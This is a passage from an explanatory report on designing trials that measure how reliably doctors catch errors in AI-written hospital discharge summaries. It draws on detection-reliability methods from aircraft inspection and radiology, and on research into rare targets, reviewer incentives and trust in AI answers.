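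The hospital should use the average curve to estimate how many errors will reach its wards. If 1,000 summaries contain errors that doctors catch 90% of the time on average, about 100 will get through, however unevenly the misses are spread. For this estimate, the doctors in the trial must be representative. AFGROW recommends sampling inspectors in proportion to the share of inspections each performs, so a doctor who does half of the reviews should get half of the weight in the average.

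An individual curve is the right one for deciding whether a particular doctor should be allowed to review summaries alone. It also matters to patients on a ward where one doctor checks everything, since better colleagues elsewhere don't protect them. In the X-ray trial, the curve for the inspector with the poorest estimated performance was the most cautious of the five, but inspectors outside the trial could perform worse than any of these five volunteers.

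A low quantile suits claims about errors that must almost never get through. A model may repeat one mistake in hundreds of summaries, for example by always misreading the same abbreviation. If doctors rarely notice that mistake, nearly all of those summaries will reach the ward uncorrected, even though the average catch rate is 90%. The quantile curve allows for such hard-to-see errors, provided the test set includes enough of them to estimate how much errors vary.

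Each of these limits needs its own confidence bound. The bounds for quantile curves and for reviewers outside the trial will be wide if only a few reviewers took part, because the analyst has little evidence of how much reviewers differ.

### How radiologists handle the same problem

Researchers who test radiologists call a trial with several readers and many patients a multi-reader, multi-case study. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023), such studies usually have 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 cases that have the disease and 25 to 100 that don't. Most compare two techniques, such as reading scans with and without AI help.

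In a widely used method, the analyst calculates a score, often the area under the ROC curve, for each radiologist with each technique. The analyst then compares the scores using a model that allows for differences between radiologists. The model also allows the scores to rise and fall together, because everyone read the same cases and an unusually easy set will raise all the scores.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish three claims that researchers can make. Their example is based on a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta using two kinds of MRI scan. They calculated how many cases a new study with five radiologists would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve:

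| The conclusion applies to | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Similar radiologists and similar cases | 213 |
| Only these radiologists, but similar cases | 126 |
| Similar radiologists, but only these cases | 166 |

The broadest claim needs the most cases because the analysis has to allow for both kinds of difference. That is the claim the hospital wants to make, since its doctors and summaries will keep changing. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for this claim, and preferably more. They advise researchers with fewer readers to limit their conclusions to the readers who took part. They also complain that researchers too often publish studies without stating which of the three claims they are making.

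Current studies of AI in radiology use these methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treated both readers and cases as samples from larger populations, and used mixed models for yes-or-no results such as the share of cancers caught. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* included 17 radiologists and 500 cases, half of them with cancer.

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that radiology researchers often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case, so that readers are less likely to remember it. *QICOM* (2026) proposes a small trial with eight readers and 24 cases, four of which reappear without warning. The repeats let the researchers measure each reader's consistency without doubling the work.

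The hospital can't use the usual radiology analysis unchanged, because that analysis gives each reader a single score that combines easy and hard cases. It needs a mixed model with difficulty as a predictor, like the one above.

### Estimating the shares for AI review

Xia and colleagues' variance shares come from X-ray images of simulated cracks and may not hold for people who check AI output. An inspector can't find a crack that leaves no trace on the image, but a doctor with the patient's record can, in principle, find every statement that contradicts it. Chance and differences in thoroughness may therefore matter more in AI review than in crack inspection, and a second reviewer may be more useful.

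In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a rough calculation from the success rates for the six silent defects gives a correlation of 0.14 between two programmers' results on the same defect. The corresponding figure in the X-ray trial is about 0.7 for cracks that inspectors find half of the time. But with only six defects, the 95% interval for the programmers runs from almost zero to about 0.6. A good scale of difficulty might also predict some of the differences between defects.

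A proper estimate requires a trial in which several reviewers separately check the same errors, at several levels of difficulty. The researchers should publish the result for each reviewer and each error, because readers can't tell from totals whether two people missed the same ones. The trial needs enough reviewers, and enough errors of each type, to measure how much reviewers and errors differ. It must also include errors a model made itself, since planted errors may be more alike.

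The hospital needs repeat reviews only to estimate a quantile curve and the value of a second look by the same reviewer. The average curve and the value of a second, different reviewer depend on the errors' share of the variance, which a crossed trial can estimate without repeats. In text, a wrong dose may be easy to remember, so the hospital should leave several weeks between reviews and mix the repeats with many new summaries.

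Finally, each item should contain only one error, as in the hospital's test set. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that people are more likely to miss a second target after finding a first. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI reviewers, which read scientific papers with four planted errors each. They caught 45% of errors when the most serious of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was merely clear. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 12 points lower to 1 point higher, so the effect may not be real. If organisers put several errors in one item, the model needs an extra term for the item, because a reviewer who skims it may miss all of them.

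## How many items and reviewers are needed

The number of items and reviewers a trial needs depends on the shape of the detection curve and on how much reviewers and errors vary. Nobody knows these exactly before the trial starts, so organisers have to estimate them from a pilot or from earlier trials.

### One level of difficulty

The simplest claim is about a single level, for example that reviewers catch at least 90% of the errors in 4-minute items. If their true catch rate is exactly 90% and the results are independent, their chance of catching all n errors is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. Reviewers with a lower catch rate are even less likely to catch them all. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* gives the same number for cracks of a single size.

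Organisers can allow k misses if they use more items. They need the smallest n for which reviewers with a 90% catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of k misses or fewer:

Σ C(n, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ < 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a good group, with a true catch rate of 95%, passes the test.

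| Misses allowed | Flawed items | Chance that a 95% group passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 11 | 179 | 81% |

The 29-item test needs few items, and a pass is good evidence that a group meets the standard. But the test fails more than three-quarters of the groups that catch 95% of errors, so a fail is almost no evidence that a group falls short. Higher standards need more items. A group must catch 59 errors out of 59 to show a rate of at least 95%, and 299 out of 299 to show at least 99%.

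The hospital's doctors actually catch 93% of errors in 4-minute summaries, so they have only a 13% chance of passing a 29-item test at that level. Giving them an 80% chance of passing would take about 540 flawed summaries, because 93% is so close to 90%.

Graded responses can reduce the number of items needed. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA method for testing one flaw size with as few as ten flaws. The analyst subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average signal and checks that the result is above the threshold. The multiple is about 2.36 for ten flaws and 1.93 for twenty. On the invented line for suspicion ratings, 2-minute summaries average 71 with a standard deviation of 15. Ten typical ratings give 71 − 2.36 × 15 = 36, which is below the threshold of 40, but twenty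 give 42 and pass. The method assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve, so it would be unsafe for doctors who either find an error or notice nothing.

### Inspection rules for a whole curve

Inspection engineers have rules of thumb for trials that estimate a full detection curve.

| | Hit/miss results | Graded results |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed sites, Department of Defense | At least 60 | At least 40 |
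| Flawed sites, AFGROW | At least 60 | At least 30 |
| Sound sites for each flawed one | 2 (AFGROW) or 3 (Department of Defense) | 3 (Department of Defense), or far fewer if the system is fully automatic (AFGROW) |

For hit/miss results, the Department of Defense adds that 120 flawed sites give a significantly more precise curve. According to AFGROW, the minimum of 60 came from a subjective view of how many results the statistical approximations need, experience with real data, and some simulated trials. Berens and Hovey had earlier recommended at least 30 specimens if their sizes were well chosen, and more if they weren't.

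Annis and Gandossi (2012) knew of no formal study behind the rule, so they tested it in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*. They first simulated thousands of trials. With 31 cracks, the software could not fit the data from about 0.4% of the trials, even though the crack sizes were centred perfectly on the true curve. They expect such failures to be more common in practice, where nobody can centre the sizes so well.

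They then counted each crack as partly a hit and partly a miss, in proportion to its true chance of detection, rather than drawing hits and misses at random. This shortcut gives the typical confidence bound in one calculation. The table shows how far the 90/95 limit typically lies above the true 90% limit.

| Cracks | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/95 limit above the true 90% limit by | 33% | 24% | 19% | 14% | 12% | 9% |

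Annis and Gandossi concluded that 60 cracks is a sensible minimum and that going beyond about 90 adds relatively little. But their percentages apply to one fairly steep curve. Berens and Hovey describe 100 simulated trials of 400 cracks each, on a flatter curve with a true 90% limit of 20.1 mm. The 90/95 limits ranged from 25 to 85 mm and averaged 45 mm, more than twice the true figure. With at least 60 cracks, the software can probably fit a curve, but the resulting limit may not be useful.

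The mix of results matters as well as their number. Knott and Schubert Kabban warned of trials in which catches and misses overlap too little or are too unevenly split. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) recommends that about half of the flaws should lie between the smallest one found and the largest one missed, and that misses should make up 30% to 50% of the results. In the hospital's trial of 63 summaries, the easiest miss was at 4 minutes and the hardest catch at 64. That range contains 71% of the summaries, and 35% of the results were misses, so the trial had enough overlap and enough misses.

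### The running example at four sizes

The calculation that gave the hospital a typical 90/95 limit of 2.0 minutes also works for larger trials. With n flawed summaries at each of the seven levels, the variance of the estimated log odds at difficulty x is

V(x) = (13.85 − 6.29x + 0.787x²)/n

The typical 90/95 limit is the difficulty x at which 5 − 1.2x − 1.645√V(x) equals ln 9. With 63 summaries at each level, the limit is x = 1.97, or 3.9 minutes.

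Suppose that the hospital adds two sound summaries for every flawed one, and that doctors spend as long on each summary as an expert's full check takes, up to their 15-minute limit. One summary from each of the seven levels then takes a doctor an hour. Four experts also do a timed check of every summary, which takes them a total of 8.5 hours for each set of seven.

| Flawed summaries | Typical 90/95 limit | Chance of supporting the claim up to 4 minutes | Doctors' hours | Experts' hours |
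|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.0 minutes | 14% | 27 | 229 |
| 126 | 2.9 minutes | 20% | 54 | 457 |
| 441 | 3.9 minutes | 45% | 189 | 1,600 |
| 1,183 | 4.4 minutes | 80% | 507 | 4,293 |

The true 90% limit is 5.0 minutes in every row. The figures come from the Wald method and are rough for the smallest trial. They assume that each flawed summary goes to one doctor and that the results are independent, so a real trial where each doctor reviews many summaries would be less precise.

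A trial of 1,183 flawed summaries would take the experts more than two years of full-time work, so hardly any hospital would run it. Testing only at 4 minutes would need 540 flawed summaries and twice as many sound ones, which would take the doctors 108 hours and the experts 432. The hospital would have to assume that its doctors do at least as well on easier summaries, and it would learn nothing about harder ones. It could also settle for a more modest claim by testing at 2 minutes. Doctors catch 98% of errors there, so even the 29-item test would give them a 53% chance of passing.

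### How many sound items

The Department of Defense suggests at least 100 opportunities for a false alarm when the rate must be below 1%, and 1,000 when it must be below 0.1%. These samples are large enough to detect a rate well above the limit, but not to show that the rate is below it. Reviewers who wrongly flag 3% of sound items have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of flagging none out of 100, so a perfect result on 100 sound items is consistent with a true rate of nearly 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 sound items with no false alarms.

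Parker and colleagues ask for only 60 unflawed sites in a hit/miss trial. They calculate that if none of these sites produces a false alarm, the false alarm rate is at most about 1%, with 50% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same result shows only that the rate is below 5%. They chose the lower confidence level because they considered 200 unflawed sites too burdensome. An organisation that quotes a false alarm limit should also state the confidence level.

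The hospital permits a false alarm rate of 10%, so it can use the same numbers as for misses. With its original 70 sound summaries, it can accept at most two false alarms, and doctors with a true false alarm rate of 5% would pass only 31% of the time. With 179 sound summaries and up to 11 false alarms, they would pass 81% of the time. Using three sound summaries for each of 63 flawed ones gives 189, slightly more than the 179 needed.

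### Where to place the items

Two trials of the same size can give very different limits if the organisers choose different difficulty levels. The table shows the typical result for 126 flawed summaries on the invented curve.

| Placement | Typical 90/95 limit |
|---|---|
| 18 at each of the seven levels | 2.9 minutes |
| Evenly spaced in minutes from 1 to 64 | 2.2 minutes |
| 63 at 4 minutes and 63 at 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
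| 54 at 4 minutes, 27 at 8 minutes and 9 at each other level | 3.3 minutes |

The second row shows that the engineers' current advice on spacing does not suit summaries. The Department of Defense now recommends spacing crack sizes evenly in plain units instead of on a logarithmic scale, because this puts more cracks near the 90% limit. Spacing summaries evenly in minutes puts fewer of them near that limit, because half are above 32 minutes, where doctors miss most of the errors.

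Testing only two neighbouring levels, as in the third row, gives a poor estimate of the slope, even though the true 90% limit lies between those levels (4 and 8 minutes). An uncertain slope makes the bound fall quickly on either side. Similarly, when Annis and Gandossi squeezed 60 cracks into a narrow range around the middle of the curve, the 90/95 limit rose from 19% to 47% above the true limit. The best range ran from cracks that inspectors find 3% of the time to those they find 97% of the time. Making the range somewhat too wide did much less harm than making it too narrow.

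They also shifted the whole range to one side. The 90/95 limit was 49% above the true limit when all the cracks were in the half of the curve below 50% detection, but only 19% above it, the same as for a centred range, when they were all in the upper half. Organisers who are unsure how good their reviewers are should therefore include too many easy items rather than too many hard ones.

The mixed placement in the last row does as well as about 180 evenly spread summaries. It requires only a rough guess about where the doctors' limit lies, and would still do slightly better than an even placement if the true limit were 2.5 or 10 minutes. Its small groups at the other levels determine the slope and may reveal a ceiling. A summary at 16 minutes carries 37 times as much information about the two-parameter curve as one at 1 minute, so a program that optimizes only for efficiency would leave out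 the easiest summaries, and the hospital would have no way to discover that its doctors sometimes skim.

### Choosing each item as the trial goes on

In psychophysics, which studies how people perceive physical stimuli, researchers often choose the next stimulus according to the answers so far. The simplest method is a staircase. The tester moves to a harder level after a run of k catches and to an easier one after any miss. The difficulty settles around the level where a run of k catches has an even chance:

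pᵏ = 0.5

With k = 1, the staircase hovers around the 50% limit. With k = 7, p is 0.5^(1/7), or 90.6%, so it hovers around the 90% limit. The hospital's doctors would then spend most of their time at 4 and 8 minutes.

Bayesian methods use every result so far, not only the last few. The program starts with a probability for each plausible curve, updates these probabilities after every answer, and picks the next difficulty that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose the only two candidates are the hospital's true curve and a curve for weaker doctors whose 90% limit is 2.5 minutes, each with a starting probability of 50%. The table shows how one result would change the probability of the true curve.

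| Next summary | Chance of a catch, true curve | Chance of a catch, weaker doctors | Probability of the true curve after a catch | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 93% | 80% | 54% | 26% |
| 16 minutes | 55% | 27% | 67% | 38% |

On average, the 16-minute summary would give the program about twice as much information, even though the program is looking for a limit at 5 minutes or below. This works only if the real curve has the assumed shape. If the doctors' catch rate never exceeds 88%, even on easy summaries, there is no 90% limit, but the program may keep choosing hard summaries and report one anyway. Organisers can prevent this by setting a minimum number of easy items in advance.

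Adaptive tests carry other risks when people review text. Difficulty no longer comes in random order, so the effects of fatigue may be mistaken for the effects of harder summaries. Doctors who notice that the summaries get easier after a miss also get feedback that real reviewers don't have. And the organisers need to score each answer immediately, which is difficult if someone has to judge a written correction.

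An adaptive test reduces the number of reviews, but it may not reduce preparation, because the organisers must have summaries ready at every level the test might reach. At the hospital, the experts' preparation takes over eight times as long as the reviews, so a two-stage trial suits it better. Doctors first review 63 summaries spread evenly over the seven levels. The experts then prepare a second batch, mainly at levels around the estimated limit. The hospital should fix the size of the second batch, and the rule for choosing its levels, before it sees the first results.

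### Stopping early and testing again

Each time a failed test is extended, the reviewers get another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a hospital plans 29 items, continues to 46 if the doctors miss one, and continues to 61 if they still haven't passed. Each stage on its own has less than a 5% chance of passing doctors whose true catch rate is 90%, but the three stages together have a 9% chance of passing them.

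A planned sequential test avoids this. In the sequential probability ratio test, the organisers keep a running score that starts at 1. To compare a 95% catch rate with a 90% one, they multiply the score by 0.95/0.90 after each catch and by 0.05/0.10 after each miss. The doctors pass when the score reaches 16 and fail when it drops to 0.21. With these limits, doctors who catch 90% of errors have about a 5% chance of passing, and doctors who catch 95% have about an 80% chance.

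To pass, a doctor must catch at least 52 errors, plus about 13 more for each miss. The test averages about 115 items for doctors who catch 95% of errors and 65 for those who catch 90%, compared with 179 in the fixed test. Some trials will run much longer than average, so the organisers need a large stock of items. The observed catch rate also becomes misleading, because a doctor who passes after 52 straight catches has an observed rate of 100% but may still miss some errors.

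Retesting on the same items is worse than adding new ones. In AFGROW's example, if an inspector misses one of 29 cracks, the organisers can't have the inspector examine the same set again and count 58 results, because the second round adds no new cracks.

Reviewers who retake the test may also remember items from the first one. Using new items prevents this, but each retest still gives reviewers another chance to pass by luck. Doctors with a true catch rate of 90% have a 5% chance of passing one 29-item test, and a 21% chance of passing at least one of five. After a failed test, the Department of Defense has the contractor look for the cause, propose a remedy and write what amounts to a new test plan. The hospital should do the same, and report the failed test along with any later success.

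### More errors or more reviewers

So far, the calculations have mostly treated results as independent. In practice each doctor reviews many summaries, and a few unusually good or bad doctors can shift the result. If differences between doctors account for a share ρ of the variance and each doctor reviews m different summaries, the variance of the average catch rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

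With a share of 10% and ten summaries per doctor, the factor is 1.9. A hospital that gives its 540 summaries to 54 doctors would therefore need nearly twice as many summaries and doctors to keep its 80% chance of success.

Engineers have divided their budgets between cracks and inspectors in very different ways. Parker and colleagues describe a 1973 NASA trial in which five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 cracks, and a set of results from "Have Cracks, Will Travel" with 98 inspectors and only 52 cracks. The first kind of trial measures differences between cracks well but differences between inspectors poorly, and the second does the reverse.

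The best split depends on prices and on the variances. At the hospital, preparing a summary takes about as long as eight reviews. Take the earlier example of a crossed design with a catch rate of 80%. With I summaries and R doctors, the variance of the measured catch rate is

0.064/I + 0.016/R + 0.080/(I × R)

and the cost, counted in reviews, is I × (8 + R). The 100 summaries and four doctors of that example cost 1,200. The table shows other ways to spend the same amount, leaving sound summaries aside.

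| Doctors | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Going from four doctors to 12 cuts the standard error by more than a quarter at no extra cost, even though the study then has 40 fewer summaries. Between 12 and 22 doctors, the standard error changes little. If differences between doctors accounted for 2% of the variance instead of 10%, and errors accounted for 48%, the best of these splits would be about seven doctors and 80 summaries.

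For the same money as the crossed design, the hospital could measure the average more precisely by preparing 133 summaries and dividing them among 33 doctors, with one doctor for each summary. The standard error would fall to 4.0 points, but the hospital would learn nothing about the value of a second reviewer.

Parker and colleagues recommend at least ten inspectors, each of whom examines the same 60 or more flaws. They also cite Air Force advice to use ten inspectors or 10% of the workforce, whichever is larger. With ten doctors and 60 summaries, the hospital would get a standard error of 5.3 points for slightly less money, so the recommended minimum suits its costs well.

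Even ten reviewers provide limited evidence about all reviewers. If all ten meet a standard, the hospital can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of its doctors would, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. NASA can conclude more because it uses more than a pass or fail result for each inspector. Parker and colleagues calculate a separate 90/95 limit for each inspector, then use the average and spread of these limits to estimate a flaw size that 90% of inspectors should be able to detect reliably. With only 60 summaries per doctor, the hospital's individual limits would be very uncertain, so much of their spread would be noise.

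AFGROW advises organisers to decide first whether they want a curve for each inspector or for a whole facility. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose. It assumes a standard of 90% detection with 95% confidence unless otherwise noted.

| Purpose | Flawed items | Sound items | Reviewers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check at one level | 29, no misses | About 60 | 10 or more, sharing the items | The level in the claim |
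| Fairer check at one level, for reviewers expected to catch 95% | 179, up to 11 misses | 179 or more | As many as possible, with few items each | The level in the claim |
| First estimate of the curve | 60 to 70 | 120 to 210 | 10 or more | Even on the doubling scale |
| A usable 90/95 limit | 126 or more | 250 or more | 10 or more, preferably 20 | Mostly near the expected limit, with some at every level |
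| One reviewer's own curve | 60 to 120 for that reviewer | 120 or more | 1 | Even on the doubling scale |
| Value of a second reviewer | About 50 | 100 or more | 12 to 20, all seeing every item | The levels that pairs will review |
| False alarm rate below 10% | – | 179, up to 11 false alarms | As many as possible | Same mix as in daily work |
| False alarm rate below 1% | – | 299, no false alarms | As many as possible | Same mix as in daily work |

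## Checking that the test resembles real review

A large trial gives an accurate detection curve only for its own conditions. If errors are rarer in daily work, or reviewers are more tired, hurried or trusting, they may catch a far smaller share of errors than the curve predicts. Adding more items doesn't solve this, because it only makes the estimate for the trial's conditions more precise.

### Testing aircraft inspectors under field conditions

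In 1991 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a centre at Sandia National Laboratories to study how reliably airlines inspect ageing aircraft. One of its first projects tested inspectors at airline maintenance facilities who use eddy-current probes to look for cracks in riveted joints. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* (Spencer, Borgonovi and colleagues, 1993) sets out the general plan. Under this plan, organisers list everything that could affect the results before a trial, such as poor light, noise, cold, the inspectors' training and recent practice, equipment calibration, and written procedures that differ between sites. They don't have to vary all these conditions, but the list helps them judge how representative the trial is.

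The test panels described in the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) imitated a joint in an aircraft's skin, with fatigue cracks of known length extending from under the rivet heads. Inspectors' performance varied substantially, but a typical eddy-current inspection had a 90% chance of detecting a crack about 2.5 mm long.

Later tests in the centre's own hangar gave better results on panels of the same kind. Spencer (1998), in *Detection Reliability for Small Cracks Beneath Rivet Heads*, reports that common eddy-current methods could reliably find 1.3 mm cracks, with false calls on less than 1% of rivets, if the operators set up the equipment carefully. The operators, who included equipment developers, sales representatives and experienced technicians, didn't know where the cracks were. The test was therefore fair, but it measured what the method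 can do when experts use it. In a typical airline inspection, cracks had to be about twice as long to be found reliably.

In another trial, the FAA tested 42 airline inspectors at their maintenance facilities on panels with real fatigue damage, and again found substantial variation between inspectors. Some of this variation may come from differences between facilities. In the visual inspection project, observers noticed that inspectors disagreed about whether an instruction to inspect "from" one frame "to" another included the frames themselves. The observers couldn't tell whether this was a facility's custom or an individual's habit.

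### The best inspector on the panels found the least on the aircraft

For the visual inspection project, 12 inspectors from four airlines each spent two days at the hangar. They did ten tasks, nine on a retired Boeing 737 and one on the cracked panels. Observers filmed them and asked them to work at their normal pace.

On the panels, the 90% limit was between 4 and 9 mm for 11 of the inspectors and 23 mm for the twelfth. False calls ranged from 2 to 40 at 382 sites without cracks. The inspectors' results on the aircraft were very different, as these four examples show:

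| Inspector | Panel cracks found, out of 117 | 90% limit on the panels | Aircraft flaws found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 9 | 77 | 4 mm | 10 |
| No. 4 | 70 | 5 mm | 31 |
| No. 12 | 50 | 6 mm | 34 |
| No. 2 | 22 | 23 mm | 34 |

Inspector 9 found the most cracks on the panels but the fewest flaws on the aircraft. Inspector 2 did worst on the panels and tied for first on the aircraft. An airline that chose between them by the panel test would have kept the inspector who did worse on the aircraft.

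The FAA researchers offer an explanation for each case. The films show that Inspector 2 looked closely at about half of the panel cracks, much as his colleagues did, but dismissed most of them, probably because he expected cracks to look different. The poorest performer on the aircraft disliked physical discomfort and had developed ways of inspecting without bending down, which kept his eyes too far from the surface. This habit had little effect on his panel results because the panels were easy to reach.

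The scale of difficulty didn't carry over to the aircraft either. For all inspectors together, the 50% limit was 3.3 mm on the panels (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 3.6 mm) and 11 cm on the aircraft (5 cm to 1.8 metres). The aircraft cracks were in many kinds of structure, and their length explained very little about who found them. The researchers concluded that a detection curve based on length makes sense only within one task and one set of conditions. Similarly, a hospital's curve for discharge summaries may not apply to, say, AI-written referral letters, even if both take four minutes to check.

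### When errors are rare

In many trials, a third or even half of the items are flawed, because sound items add nothing to the detection curve. In daily work, perhaps one item in a hundred is flawed, and people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task loosely modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

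Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues found a strong effect in further experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They concluded that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one but can distinguish targets from other objects just as well.

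The evidence closest to professional review comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% in a separate test that used the same cases, so that half had cancer.

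The suspicion ratings from the running example show how this can happen without any loss of skill. Flawed 4-minute summaries get an average rating of 62 and sound ones 20, both with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose doctors choose their threshold to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a share q of the summaries is flawed, the best threshold is

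T = 41 + (15²/42) × ln((1 − q)/q)

Here 41 is the midpoint between the two averages and 42 is the distance between them. The formula gives these results:

| Share of summaries with an error | Best threshold | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 92% | 8% |
| 10% | 53 | 73% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 66 | 40% | 0.1% |

When errors are rare, a moderate suspicion is usually wrong, so doctors learn to ignore it. Doctors who catch 40% of errors in daily work would catch 92% in a test where half of the summaries are flawed. Real doctors may adjust less to the error rate than this example assumes. They also shouldn't treat a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold for flagging a summary at a 1% error rate is still 41.

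Rarity reduces detection less when errors are unmistakable. Flight Safety Foundation's *U.K. CAA Cites Inadequately Defined Inspection Procedures For Human Errors* (1995) describes a UK Civil Aviation Authority study in which 11 inspectors spent six days scanning a simulated joint with an eddy-current probe. A crack or cluster of cracks appeared about once in 150 fasteners. The inspectors missed only 29 of 4,300 cracked fasteners, and five of the 11 missed none.

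The inspectors were also supposed to report faint signals typical of thick paint, which can hide a crack. In the second phase of the study, these signals appeared at fewer than one in 2,000 fasteners, and eight inspectors missed 54 of 81. Rarity may be only part of the reason, since the signals were also weak. The investigators thought that inspectors had concentrated on what they saw as their main job. A doctor who mainly looks for wrong doses might similarly overlook a rare type of error.

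A trial at the natural error rate would take a lot of doctors' time. If 1% of summaries are flawed, doctors have to review about 2,900 of them to encounter 29 errors, which takes 193 hours at 4 minutes each. The hospital can instead estimate how the rarity of errors affects the catch rate at one level of difficulty. One group of doctors reviews a set in which a third of the summaries are flawed, and a similar group reviews a set in which 5% are. With 60 flawed summaries in each set, the second set has 1,200 summaries and takes 80 hours to review. Neither group should know in advance what share of its summaries are flawed. If the catch rate falls from 93% to 80%, the hospital shouldn't claim that doctors catch 90% of errors in daily work.

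### The price of vigilance

As AI errors become rarer, reviewers can lose motivation as well as suspicion. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations, that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Checking takes effort, and nearly all of that effort is wasted when the AI is rarely wrong. An organisation might then rationally forgo human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its reviewers engaged.

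A simplified calculation shows how the price can rise. Suppose careful checking costs a doctor effort worth $1 per summary and catches 90% of errors, while a careless glance catches none. The hospital can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each summary that causes no trouble later. If a share e of the summaries is flawed, careful checking raises the doctor's chance of a bonus by only 0.9e. To make careful checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least

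$1/(0.9e)

This amount is $11 when 10% of summaries are flawed, $111 at 1% and $1,111 at 0.1%. The hospital would have to pay it for almost every summary, because almost all of them are fine.

Doctors also care about their patients and their reputations, so it should take less money to get them to review carefully. But a trial can completely hide a weak incentive to review carefully, because its reviewers often get extra pay, know that someone will score them, and find an error every few items. The hospital should test its doctors under their normal pay and workload, and list any special reward among the conditions of its claim.

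Wharton also reports that a possible remedy is an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses across tasks, because people can then direct their effort better. For the hospital, a model that often confuses drug dates but rarely gets doses wrong may be easier to oversee than one that makes the same number of errors at random.

### Believing that the AI is usually right

Reviewers in a trial may suspect every item because they know that the organisers have planted errors. In real work, such as on a hospital ward, they expect the AI to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants this expectation by telling them that an AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were right for 75% of the questions.

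In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered on their own and estimated the probability that they were right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

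After talking to the AI, participants were right 71% of the time. If they had accepted all its original answers, they would have scored 75% without catching any of its errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when the AI is usually right.

Each participant got one question that the AI had originally answered wrongly, giving 192 chances to catch an error. Participants chose the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. But in 20 of the 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The researchers credited only 40 cases, or 21% of all 192, to participants who had exposed contradictions or worked out the answer from what they learned.

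Participants who had read arguments for both sides were significantly more accurate on questions the AI got wrong, and they moved less towards the AI's answer in general. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit, and the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate. The researchers had not planned the analysis of questions the AI got wrong, so that result needs to be replicated.

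The second study gave people more time and independent sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model, then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Afterward, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirm one claim in an answer start to trust the whole answer. For example, an answer about a legal dispute may describe the law correctly and then apply it wrongly. But wrong answers may also have had more support online than right ones, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

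The last 39 participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they received $15 for each correct answer. Ten other freelancers did the research without seeing the AI's answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had seen it, and two of them scored higher than all 106 main participants. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the result is only a hint that seeing the AI's answer first can hold good researchers back.

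The hospital can bring doctors' beliefs about the model during the test closer to those they hold in daily work by using doctors who have worked with it for some weeks and giving them the same description of its reliability that the ward receives. It can also test a different order of work, in which doctors note the main drugs and diagnoses from the patient's record before opening the summary. This takes longer, so the test should include the extra time.

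### Help from another AI

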